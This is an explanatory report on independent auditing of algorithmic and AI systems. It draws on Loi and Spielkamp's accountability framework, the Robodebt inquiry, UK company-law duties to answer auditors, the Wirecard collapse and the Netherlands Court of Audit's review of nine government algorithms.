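# Independent AI auditing and the duty to answer an auditor's questions

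## How an auditor's questions could give the public indirect control

In an independent AI audit, someone outside the organisation that builds or runs an AI system examines the system or the people responsible for it. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a law, a standard or the organisation's own promises, and reports the result. New York City requires audits of software that helps employers choose job applicants, the European Union requires them of the largest online platforms, and some companies commission them voluntarily. Most citizens could not inspect such systems themselves, but an audit might let them keep some control over the systems through an auditor who can.

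The *operator* is the company or public body that builds or runs the system and must answer for it. The *external auditor* is the outside person or organisation that examines the system or the operator's conduct. The *mandate* is the law, order or contract that sets out what the auditor must examine, what it may demand and who receives its report.

An auditor can get some of the evidence by testing the software, but tests will not show why the operator bought it, which faults the staff already knew about, or what the lawyers advised. To learn those things, the auditor has to question people. Their answers help only if they are true, and an operator with something to hide has a reason to distort them.

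### Internal, commissioned and uninvited audits

In an internal audit, the operator's own staff examine the system. They have full access and can step in before launch. But operators rarely share the results, and outsiders do not regard such audits as credible or independent, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Internal auditors may also share the blind spots of the teams they review, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes of AI in American government agencies.

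In a commissioned audit, the operator hires an outsider, and a contract fixes what the outsider will examine. In an uninvited audit, journalists, academics or non-profit groups work without a contract, choosing their own questions and using whatever they can obtain. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS this way and found racial bias in the program, which the US justice system uses to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The method's weakness is that the operator does not have to answer questions. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which was based on a partial copy of the social network's code, lists the points where the investigation stopped because there were no engineers to ask or because X had not disclosed settings.

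The literature has no agreed labels for these arrangements. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the operator did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to ostensibly independent parties engaged to conduct an audit, usually against a fixed standard, and notes that people do not conventionally consider the work of journalists and academics to be auditing. Legal mandates complicate the labels further, because a law may assign a state auditor, or it may require the operator to hire a private one, in which case the law sets the task but the operator pays.

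### What accountability requires

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) explains how an auditor's questions could serve the public. Loi was at the University of Zurich and Spielkamp at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that keeps an inventory of AI ethics guidelines.

Loi and Spielkamp start from the premise that an official who delegates part of a decision to software remains responsible for it. Ideally, the software carries out the official's aims and the official understands how. Real offices fall short of this ideal in ways that make the official's answers less informative. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a personnel officer who ranks job candidates with a rating program. Her managers encourage her to use it in every case, give her little time and have trained her badly, so she does not know that it is unsuitable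 for the post. If someone asks for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the rating looked like the fairest and most accurate method she had, but this tells the questioner almost nothing. Her managers and the program's developer could say more, but a rule that lets the public question only the official does not reach either of them.

On this view, accountability is a relation between whoever acts and someone else, and it has three elements. The first is responsibility, which means that an action or choice has to belong to someone. The second is answerability, which means that this person is able and willing to give the reasons for a decision and that the other party is entitled to ask for them. The third is the possibility of sanction, which Loi and Spielkamp interpret broadly to include moral blame and the loss of customers as well as legal punishment.

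They conclude from this that, at a minimum, somebody outside the organisation must be entitled, in law or in fact, to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. Careful documentation, testing and monitoring are good practice, but they do not make an operator accountable while it alone decides what to disclose. An auditor with a right to ask can raise topics that a company chose not to cover in its own report.

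### From citizens to the benefits office

The party that questions an operator need not be the party that punishes it, so Loi and Spielkamp can distinguish two forms of public accountability. In the direct form, the operator explains itself to the public. In the indirect form, it explains itself to an auditor, possibly in confidence, and the public acts through its institutions. They model the indirect form on company accounts, which the law requires auditors to check, and also find it in what was then the EU's draft law on online platforms.

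A benefits office might use software to give each claim a risk score and have its staff investigate the claims with the highest scores. Citizens elect a parliament, which could pass a statute that appoints an auditor, gives it the right to question the office about the score and makes it an offence to mislead the auditor. The auditor could then ask which data feed the score, how many investigations find nothing wrong, whether some groups of claimants face more of them, who set the cut-off and whether any lawyer objected. The office would have to reply truthfully. If only the software's supplier knew the answer, the statute would have to cover the supplier too.

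If the office refuses to answer or lies, the auditor can go to court, which applies the penalty parliament set. If the answers are true and reveal a fault, the report goes to parliament, which can amend the law, withhold the money or press the minister to switch the software off. At the next election, voters judge what parliament did. The claimants never see the code or the files. They exercise control through lawmakers, courts and the auditor, who each have a different power over the office. This is what Loi and Spielkamp mean by indirect control by the public.

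### Two arguments for the chain

One reason to build such a chain is that people who expect questions may behave better. An office that knows an auditor will ask about pointless investigations has a reason to count and reduce them. Loi and Spielkamp acknowledge that direct publicity may not have this effect, because ordinary people have limited ability to assess a technical system, and public attention may settle on the few cases that interest the media, leaving every other operator with little incentive. Unlike the general public, an auditor has the skill to assess the system and is assigned to do so. Evidence could still defeat this argument, since whether audits improve conduct is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from one audit regime to the next.

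The other reason is democratic. People who govern themselves have a right, and on this view a duty, to control those who govern on their behalf. Loi and Spielkamp give the example of a software supplier whose chief executive thinks more sensitively about social questions than anyone in the government. She builds her own principles into the software she sells to the administration, and citizens fare better than they would have under the government's specification. Despite the better results, they are not governing themselves, because the rules they live under were chosen by someone who does not answer to them. Loi and Spielkamp describe this as a benign form of technocracy.

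Suppose audits of the benefits office change nothing, and the office makes the same errors about the same claimants as before. The first argument then fails, but the second, democratic argument survives because the citizens' entitlement to an account does not depend on what they do with it. That argument fails, though, if the office can lie without penalty or if nobody who receives the report has the power to act on it, because citizens then hold the entitlement in name only. Loi and Spielkamp also acknowledge that some people will find the principle unpersuasive, especially if the public turns out to have neither the interest nor the skill to join the debate.

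### Sixteen guidelines for the public sector

Loi and Spielkamp then looked for these ideas in official guidance. From the 172 documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory, they selected the 16 directly connected to the public sector, including British government guidance on AI, New Zealand's algorithm charter and Canada's directive on automated decisions. One researcher coded the texts for goals, such as avoiding discrimination, and for required actions, such as monitoring.

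The guidelines contained many provisions for internal control, including documentation, testing, risk assessment, staff training and contingency plans. The British guidance also required "a continuous chain of responsibility" across everyone who designs and runs a project, and several documents provided for people to contest automated decisions. However, Loi and Spielkamp found little awareness that accountability through auditors rests on different entitlements from accountability through publication. The guidelines presented accountability as desirable or necessary, often without explaining why or what it entails. Some required processes that resemble auditing, but it remained unclear who may question the operator, with what entitlement, and with what liability if the auditor does the job badly.

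The finding rests on one coder's reading of 16 texts, mostly from 2019 and 2020, and Loi and Spielkamp do not count how many included each element. A right to demand answers normally requires a statute or a contract, so a guideline is unlikely to contain one. The finding is better evidence of how officials thought about accountability at the time than of what powers auditors had.

### The right to ask and the duty to ask

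Loi and Spielkamp give the auditor a *right to ask*, an entitlement to put specific questions to the operator, but they do not say when the auditor must use it. A *duty to ask* would oblige the auditor to make the inquiries that its mandate requires. Loi and Spielkamp write that auditors need clear responsibilities, which leaves room for such a duty, but they do not spell one out. An auditor with only the right could question the benefits office about the cost of its software, never ask about the law, and accurately report that the office had answered every question.

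An independent official questioned a real benefits office about Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used an automated process to spread a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights and compare the result with what the recipient had reported. People who could not explain a difference received a demand for repayment. Many had irregular work, so the average was often wrong. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government departments, opened an inquiry, and the department paused the scheme to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with law and policy, and it resumed. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging broke social security law, and the scheme ended shortly afterwards.

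The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that a senior official of a second department, Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's inquiry. The report quotes an earlier Royal Commission's conclusion that the official did not mention, at a meeting, legal advice from 2014 that cast doubt on averaging. The Ombudsman later received that advice with a false explanation, and without the instructions that would have shown the explanation was false. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer the official to prosecutors. It decides on the balance of probabilities, and a criminal court could not admit the key statements witnesses had made to it. The sanction was a published finding, made nine years after the false answers, when the official had already retired.

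The Ombudsman's questioning was also weak. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in the Canberra Times, quotes the Royal Commission's view that neither department had satisfactorily answered whether the scheme was legal. The Commission thought the Ombudsman should have seriously considered taking advice from the government's solicitor, or at least have formally recommended that the department seek outside advice. According to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022), senior officials "effectively co-wrote" the Ombudsman's report, which a minister then used to defend the scheme. The audit thus made the scheme more credible when doubts about it were strongest. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the settlement with its victims was A$1.2 billion.

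The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that department heads and their staff have a statutory duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman have a further power to obtain information. Parliament acted on both, and the new law began on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. The law also made it an offence not to give the Ombudsman reasonable facilities, as TheLawyerMag reported in *Federal government strengthens accountability measures after Robodebt inquiry*. These measures apply to the operator, in this case the department under investigation. Only one of the Royal Commission's five recommendations about Ombudsman investigations gave the Ombudsman a new task, which was to log communications with the department. None required the Ombudsman to raise the legal question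 and press it until somebody answered.

### How much control the public gets

The Ombudsman's powers came from a statute. A private company can also agree by contract to let an auditor question it, and Loi and Spielkamp hold that the auditor is then equally entitled to truthful answers. The public is in a weaker position because it is not a party to the contract, and its main sanction is to think less of the company and buy from others. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that such an audit produces accountability only if a company gains trust when it controls its system well and loses trust when it controls it badly.

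Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In July 2020 the auditors published a severe 89-page report, and Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would not make every change they called for. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* treats the episode as evidence that damage to reputation is not enough to force reform. Companies sometimes also restrict access to an audit's results. HireVue, which sells AI tools for hiring, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but anyone who wanted to see the result had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The job applicants whom such a tool assesses are not the seller's customers, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

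An operator that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and readers of a favourable report cannot easily tell whether it did. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) states, "Whoever pays the checker owns the checker," and cites Enron, the American energy company whose auditor earned millions from it and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. The claim is too strong as a general rule, since Facebook paid for its civil rights audit and got a damning one.

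An honest auditor can still produce an audit that reveals little about the work being audited. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* traces the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects an audit produces records and procedures for the auditor to check, and the work behind them may go unexamined. At the benefits office, the auditor might confirm that a manager signed a risk policy and that a committee met every quarter, but never find out whether the score picks the wrong people.

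When an operator presents an inadequate audit as proof of good conduct, critics call it *audit-washing*, by analogy with greenwashing. The fault can lie in the standard that the auditor follows. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of the software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. It argues that an audit can fail to deliver what a standard's drafters wanted even when it arguably complies with the wording. A duty to ask questions is open to the same abuse if the mandate reduces it to a fixed list, because the auditor can then read out the list and stop. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI companies, recommends instead that auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge.

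*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves the word "control" for operational measures to prevent failures, taken before or while a system runs. It calls review after the event and policy-level supervision "oversight". By that usage, an audit of a system already in use on real people or real tasks is oversight. The auditor of the benefits office may conclude that the score is unlawful but cannot switch it off. Citizens gain control only when the finding reaches a minister, court or parliament that has the power to do so and uses it. "Indirect public control" is therefore a reasonable name only for the whole process, from the audit to the decision to act on its finding.

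Loi and Spielkamp respond to doubts about the auditor by arguing that auditors must themselves be accountable to the public. They argue that the state should be able to sanction the auditor as well as the operator, and that the law should define the auditor's responsibilities and liabilities. Otherwise, the auditor becomes one more participant in a system where nobody can say who was at fault. Official bodies in the United States and Britain already supervise the auditors of company accounts, though Loi and Spielkamp note in a footnote that such systems "often fail, sometimes spectacularly".

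Several proposals would apply the principle to AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists further options, including a ban on selling other services to the audited company, government selection of auditors, and legal liability for false assurance. Most of these rules deal with loyalty, so an independent auditor who worked through a poor checklist would satisfy nearly all of them. Liability comes closest to addressing the failure in the Ombudsman's inquiry, if it covers questions an auditor should have asked but did not.

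## Financial auditors and the questions a company must answer

Company law has dealt with evasive companies for much longer than AI policy has. Shareholders cannot inspect a company's books themselves, so an outside auditor does it for them and has to question the people who kept the books. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 sets out what the auditor must investigate, whom the auditor may question and the penalties for lying in response. These provisions are detailed enough to serve as a model for a mandate to audit AI, although prosecutors have rarely used them.

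### The duty to investigate

*Companies Act 2006, Section 498* (2006) is the closest the Act comes to requiring auditors to ask questions. The auditor must carry out "such investigations as will enable him to form an opinion" on whether the company has kept adequate accounting records and whether its accounts agree with them. For a quoted company, the auditor must also check part of the report on directors' pay. The section does not list any questions. An auditor who worked through a checklist and still could not tell whether the records were adequate would not have met the section's requirements.

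If the auditor does not obtain all the information and explanations it believes it needs, it must also say so in its report. For example, if a finance director refuses to explain a £5 million payment to a consultant, and the auditor believes it needs the explanation, the auditor must report that it did not obtain everything it needed.

When nothing is missing, auditors use standard wording. In the 2023 accounts of a Wessex Water finance company, the auditor listed the failures that the Act would have required it to report, including not having received "all the information and explanations we require for our audit". It wrote that it had nothing to report on any of them. This wording has legal weight because section 507 of the Act, which Better Regulation reproduces, makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly omit a required statement about missing explanations from the report.

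However, the auditor judges what is necessary to the best of its own "knowledge and belief", so an auditor who never realises that a question matters has nothing to disclose. The Ombudsman that examined Robodebt could have met this requirement if it honestly believed it had heard enough about the scheme's legality. That kind of failure would have to be dealt with through professional standards or a negligence claim.

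### Whom the auditor may question

*Companies Act 2006, Section 499* (2006) gives an auditor access to the company's books at all times and the right to require whatever information or explanations "he thinks necessary", so the company does not decide what is relevant. The auditor may question any officer or employee, so it can ask the clerk who entered the figures instead of relying on the finance director. It may also question anyone else who holds the company's books or is accountable for them, such as an outside bookkeeping firm. The right extends to British subsidiaries, their staff and their auditors, and to people who have since left, if the question concerns their time there. For subsidiaries abroad, the official notes on *Sections 498 to 502* explain that the auditor can require the parent company to obtain the answers.

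A company's customers and banks are mostly outside this list of people who must answer an auditor's questions. To get information from them, an auditor normally needs both the company's consent and their cooperation. An AI law that copied the list word for word would have a similar gap. The auditor of a benefits office could require answers from every official who used a risk score, but could require them from the supplier that designed the score only if the supplier also held the office's records.

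### Incriminating answers and legal advice

An employee who has committed fraud may have to answer an auditor's questions about it. Section 499 has no exception for incriminating answers, but it limits their use. If an auditor requires a statement, prosecutors cannot use it as evidence against the person who made it, except in a prosecution for misleading the auditor.

If a clerk admits to the auditor that she forged an invoice, prosecutors cannot use the admission to convict her of forgery, though they can still use the invoice and her colleagues' testimony. If she falsely says the invoice is genuine, they can use that statement to prosecute her for lying to the auditor. She is therefore safer telling the truth in a criminal court, but her employer can still dismiss or sue her because the protection covers only criminal proceedings.

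*Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, an opinion piece published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, calls the protection a "get out of jail free" card for people who knowingly mislead auditors. That overstates the case, since the lie itself remains a crime. But prosecutors cannot use a director's false explanation to the auditor as evidence that the director committed a larger fraud on investors.

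Legal advice gets stronger protection, because nobody has to disclose information covered by legal professional privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. The most important document in the Robodebt inquiry was legal advice, and a British company could lawfully refuse to give its auditor advice of that kind. But it could not safely tell the auditor that unfavourable advice was favourable, because that would be a false statement. If the auditor believed it needed the advice to complete the audit, it would have to report that it had not received everything it needed.

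The privilege has a good reason behind it, since managers might stop asking lawyers difficult questions if they expected an auditor to read the lawyers' letters. For an AI audit, it could be a serious drawback, because whether a system is legal may be the main thing the public wants to know. A mandate could reduce this problem by having the auditor obtain its own legal opinion, as the Royal Commission thought the Ombudsman should have considered doing.

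### Penalties for lying and for silence

Section 501 of the Act makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give the auditor an oral or written statement that is "misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular". Because recklessness is enough, a manager can commit the offence by assuring the auditor that a figure is correct while aware that it may well be wrong. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine, or both.

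Failing to answer without delay is also an offence, unless it was not reasonably practicable to provide the information, but it carries a much lighter penalty than lying. The only penalty is a fine of up to level 3 on the standard scale, which is £1,000 in England and Wales. If these penalties were the only consideration, a director with something serious to hide would do better to refuse than to lie. But the auditor can ask a court for an injunction ordering the director to answer, and defying a court order can lead to prison. The auditor may also have to disclose the refusal to shareholders, and for a company that depends on investors this could be a heavier sanction than the fine.

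### What directors must volunteer

A director can answer every question truthfully and still conceal a problem that the auditor never asked about. *Companies Act 2006, Section 418* (2006) addresses this by requiring the directors' report to include a statement covering every director in office when the board approves the report. The statement must confirm that each director is aware of no information relevant to the audit that the auditor does not have, and has taken all the steps he or she ought to have taken to find such information and make sure the auditor knows of it. Those steps include asking the other directors.

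A director commits an offence if the statement is false, they knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was, and they did not take reasonable steps to stop the board from approving the report. The maximum sentence is again two years in prison. A director therefore cannot rely on the auditor's failure to ask. The rule does not apply to companies that use an audit exemption.

The British government wants to abolish the directors' report to reduce paperwork, but proposes to keep this statement and place it just above the directors' signature on the balance sheet. It argues in *Annex A* to its consultation on company reporting that the statement is important in "focusing the minds of directors".

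### Enforcement in Britain and the United States

These duties are strict in law, but the contributor to ICAEW noted an "absence of successful cases" for misleading auditors, even after several accounting scandals. The writer suspected that prosecutors did not consider the offence serious enough to pursue, and pointed out that shoplifting goods worth more than £200 carries a maximum sentence of seven years. Fear of the law may still lead some people to tell auditors the truth, but that fear is likely to weaken if prosecutors never enforce it.

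The British government planned a new regulator that could investigate and sanction directors as well as auditors, according to the IoD's *The Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill*. The government dropped the bill in January 2026, after almost eight years of reviews and debate. Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) quotes a minister who said the priority was "to promote economic growth and reduce administrative burdens".

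American law mainly prohibits deceiving or pressuring auditors. Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, prohibits a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, applies the ban through Rule 13b2-2. The rule also prohibits officers and directors from omitting a material fact if the omission would make their statements to the auditor misleading.

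The rule is broader than the British offence in some ways. It covers pressure, so a finance director who threatened to dismiss the audit firm unless it approved a false figure could break it without lying. A person who coerces or manipulates an auditor can break the rule if they should have known that their conduct could make the accounts misleading, whereas the British offence requires knowledge or recklessness. But the British offence applies to any employee who misleads the auditor, including one who acts alone.

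The larger difference is in enforcement. The SEC can bring civil cases itself, without persuading a criminal prosecutor, and a wilful breach can also lead to a criminal trial with a maximum sentence of 20 years. ICAEW's contributor cites the SEC's successful cases against managers who misled auditors as evidence that such cases are not too hard to win. The comparison suggests that an AI mandate needs both a statutory offence and an enforcement body with the power and motive to bring cases.

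### Why an answer is not enough evidence

Criminal penalties discourage lies but do not help an auditor identify them. The international auditing standards therefore require *professional scepticism*, meaning a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence. The auditor must not accept weak evidence just because managers seem honest, though it does not have to assume that they are dishonest.

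International Standard on Auditing 500 treats inquiry as one of several ways to gather evidence. An auditor can also inspect documents, watch staff at work, redo calculations, look for unusual patterns and seek confirmation from outsiders. According to the standard, inquiry alone does not ordinarily provide enough evidence that the accounts are free of material misstatement. A manager's explanation of an unpaid invoice may tell the auditor where to look, but the auditor still has to check that explanation against other evidence.

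ICAEW notes in guidance on the roles of directors and auditors that evidence from independent sources outside the company is often more reliable, although an audit does not always require it. To confirm a bank balance, the auditor usually checks the bank's address independently, then writes to the bank and asks it to reply directly to the auditor. If the company delivers the bank's letter instead, someone there could have altered or forged it.

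At the end of the audit, managers sign *written representations* under International Standard on Auditing 580. They confirm that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, given the auditor all relevant information and access, and recorded every transaction. The auditor must obtain these statements but may not treat them as sufficient evidence on their own. The auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts if managers refuse to sign the required confirmations or if there are serious enough doubts about their integrity.

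A signed letter is still useful because it makes managers consider whether they have left anything out, and makes it harder for them to claim later that the auditor misunderstood a conversation. ICAEW's contributor complains that the British model letter is too general to support enforcement, and would prefer representations about the specific problems that audit inspectors keep finding. Managers have much less room to dispute a statement that a named account held a given sum on 31 December than a promise to have disclosed "all relevant information", where they can argue about what was relevant.

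### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020, after the accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for years. It reported large profits from card payments that partner companies supposedly processed for it, mainly in Asia. Wirecard said much of the money was in bank accounts that a trustee managed on its behalf. EY had to find out whether the money was there.

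The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that, for the years 2016 to 2018, EY had not checked directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. The trustee could only report what a bank supposedly held, so its papers, which may have looked like outside evidence, were no substitute for a reply sent directly from the bank to EY.

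By the time EY audited Wirecard's 2019 accounts, the company was claiming to have €1.9 billion in two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said the documents supporting this claim were false and Wirecard was not a customer. EY refused to approve the accounts, and Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. EY never signed off on the full €1.9 billion, but it had approved earlier accounts that included supposed trustee balances.

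EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties and argued that even a thorough audit may not detect collusion. A corrupt bank employee could indeed confirm a false balance, but that does not explain why EY failed to ask the Singapore bank. An accountant who investigated the audits for a German parliamentary inquiry found "serious failings", according to a judgment printed in WPK Magazin (2026). He could not understand from the documents he reviewed how EY had given the 2016 accounts an unqualified opinion. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

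The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027 in the criminal case against Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants, as Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported in December. Braun has spent more than six years in custody, according to n-tv's *Ex-Wirecard-Chef Braun bereut seinen Umgang mit Marsalek* (2026). He says he was a victim of the fraud, a defence the judges called baseless in September 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug*.

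Investors' claims against EY have moved more slowly. A Bavarian court, the BayObLG, was hearing a test case meant to settle the questions common to thousands of lawsuits. Its *Teil-Musterentscheid v. 28.02.2025* (2025) held that an audit opinion did not count as the auditor's own public information to the capital market under the test-case law then in force. The court reasoned that the auditor does not itself communicate the opinion to the market and had not taken on the task of doing so. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed the decision, as Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reported in October.

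Schebitz (2026), in *Wirecard*, explains that the ruling prevents investors from using the old test-case procedure against the auditor, EY. The ruling does not clear EY of negligence. Investors' lawyers welcomed it because they want to resume the individual lawsuits that courts had suspended, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). Those lawsuits matter more because shareholders can expect little from Wirecard itself. Reiter and Kleinmann (2026), in *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate*, explain that the insolvent company will pay shareholders only if money remains after it has paid its ordinary creditors.

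### What carries over to AI

Most of the legal duties in financial auditing could apply to AI auditing with few changes. A statute could let an auditor question engineers, former employees and suppliers. It could also punish anyone who misled the auditor and require the auditor to report refusals to answer. It could require executives to sign a statement that they had withheld nothing relevant, including test results that the auditor did not know to request. The statute should also specify who may rely on the auditor's report, because the Wirecard investors spent years in a test case that turned out not to cover their claims against EY.

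The standard for judging the answers is harder to transfer to AI auditing. Accounting rules define what counts as revenue or an asset, and financial auditors have long experience deciding when an error is large enough to matter. Most AI systems have no settled equivalent. Two competent auditors could agree on every fact about a benefits office's risk score and still disagree about whether it was fair, because they used different measures of fairness.

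This also makes it harder to punish false answers. A court can decide whether €1 billion was in a bank account, but it would struggle to decide whether "we tested the system thoroughly" was false. An AI auditor can reduce the problem by asking for facts, such as which tests the operator ran before launch, which of them the system failed, and who approved the launch after seeing the results. Precise answers can be proved false even when nobody agrees on how safe or fair the system should be.

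Independent confirmation is also harder to find. EY could have written to a bank, but the operator of an AI system often holds the only copies of its test results and internal messages. Other organisations may have part of the evidence. A cloud provider has records of the computing power it sold, and people who claimed benefits have the letters the office sent them. For much of the rest, the auditor would have to inspect the operator's records or test the system, which the operator might change soon after the audit. A bank balance on 31 December, by contrast, is fixed, so an auditor can still check it months later.

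## State audit offices and the algorithms of public bodies

A state audit office checks how ministries spend public money and reports to parliament, which can then question the minister responsible. As public bodies have handed more of their work to software, some audit offices have begun to examine that too. This arrangement closely matches the indirect control that Loi and Spielkamp describe. The Dutch office has audited algorithms several times since 2021, so its record also includes what happened after its reports came out.

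### The power to demand an explanation

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines the government's accounts every year and studies whether policies work, but it does not try cases. Its *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024) describes the institution as an independent High Council of State with special powers to audit.

A Dutch ministry that ignores requests for information from the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) breaks the Government Accounts Act 2016. When a parliamentary committee asked in 2026 how often this happens, the Court replied in *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026) that it is exceptional. However, the Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department, had just failed to meet a repeated request, for the first time in the recent past.

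In Britain, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office a similar power when studying whether departments get value for money. The auditor may see the documents that the study reasonably requires, and whoever holds them or is accountable for them must provide the necessary information and explanations. This resembles the company auditor's right to ask questions, but the 1983 Act does not make it an offence to mislead the auditor. It also gives the auditor no right to question the merits of a department's policy objectives. The auditor could examine whether a fraud-detection program catches fraud at a reasonable cost, but not whether the government should be trying to catch that kind of fraud.

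### How the Court chose nine algorithms

The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) wrote one in consultation with many public bodies (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The Court first published this framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), a survey that found that the government's use of algorithms centred on its own interests rather than those of citizens. It published the first full audit against the framework in May 2022 as *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested").

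The auditors started with the list from their 2021 survey and added cases from the press, the National Ombudsman, a research institute and colleagues who audit individual ministries. They picked algorithms that strongly affect people or businesses and that they thought most likely to be used improperly. They also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex technology. The Court warned readers that, because the auditors deliberately chose high-risk algorithms, the results cannot show how the average government algorithm performs.

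Every algorithm also had to be in use, which excluded the most notorious candidate, a risk model that the Dutch benefits office had used since 2013 to select claims for manual checks. The data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory, and the office stopped using it in July 2020. The Court had originally selected this model, but it was no longer in use when the audit began, so the Court audited the same office's housing benefit software instead.

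### From questions to verdicts

The framework has eight questions on governance, 24 on the model and its data and 15 on privacy, followed by a set on IT management. All four sets also cover ethical principles such as fairness. Each question addresses a stated risk. For example, outside experts may build an algorithm and then leave with the knowledge of how it works, so the auditor asks whether the public body has recorded agreements with them. The auditor also asks whether the data contain unwanted bias, and whether the body changes employees' access rights when they leave or move to another job.

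The public body had to explain how it limited each risk and provide supporting documents. The auditors assessed this material, sent the body their assessment for comment, and revised it in light of the reply and any further documents. At least two people made each assessment before the whole team compared the results across all nine algorithms.

The auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk by default, but they could rate the risk lower if the context or another measure justified it. An algorithm failed if even one important element had a high remaining risk.

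| Public body | What the algorithm does | Verdict and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence agency | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Passed |
| Fines collection agency | Finds the address for a traffic fine from a number plate | Passed |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data exchange | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Passed |
| Enterprise agency | Rates the risk of applications for pandemic grants | Failed on IT management |
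| Benefits office | Assesses housing benefit applications | Failed on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed on IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed in several areas |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed in several areas |
| Identity data agency | Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed in several areas |

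The three algorithms that passed were all technically simple. None of the bodies using the six that failed knew whether only authorised staff could open the data or change the algorithm. An unauthorised change to the pension software, for example, could affect many people's payments before anyone noticed.

Most of the bodies did not check for bias, so the Court could not rule out that some algorithms treated certain groups unfairly. In most cases the auditors saw the models and could follow in outline how they worked. But the Court lists only documents, interviews and observation during the interviews as its methods, and no bias tests of its own. It could therefore report that checks were missing, but not whether anyone had suffered as a result.

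An algorithm could meet the Court's requirements even though nobody knew how many of its alerts were right. The Inlichtingenbureau's algorithm, which passed, compares records such as vehicle ownership and student grants to help municipalities find welfare payments that may be wrong. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of written questions and answers published by the lower house, records that members of parliament asked how often its alerts proved correct and that the government replied it had no figures.

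### The passport photo checker

When someone applies for a Dutch passport, an official looks at the photo and an algorithm advises on whether it meets the quality rules. The identity data agency was responsible for the algorithm but had outsourced its development and management to a private supplier. The contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, and the agency could not check whether it still worked as intended and did not know which variables it used. The agency had not carried out a privacy assessment either.

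The Court could not see the variables either. It pointed out that the software might reject photos of people of a certain nationality more often than others, and nobody at the agency could say whether it did. A penalty for lying would not have helped the auditors find out, because even officials who answered honestly could not have told them.

In October 2022 the government told parliament more about the algorithm, which checks whether the head fills enough of the frame, whether it is centred and whether the eyes are level, partly by analysing contrasts between pixels. The official makes the final decision and can overrule the algorithm. A check that relies on contrast could work less well on some faces than on others. The agency would need rejection rates for different groups of people to find out.

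In this audit, the Court questioned the public bodies, and some that had outsourced their IT either gave it no information about the supplier's security controls or could not show that the controls worked. An auditor might try to question the supplier directly, but Dutch politicians have disagreed about how far an audit office's powers should extend beyond government. An amendment (Tweede Kamer, 2016) cites advice from the Council of State, which reviews bills, against widening the Court's powers over outside people and organisations.

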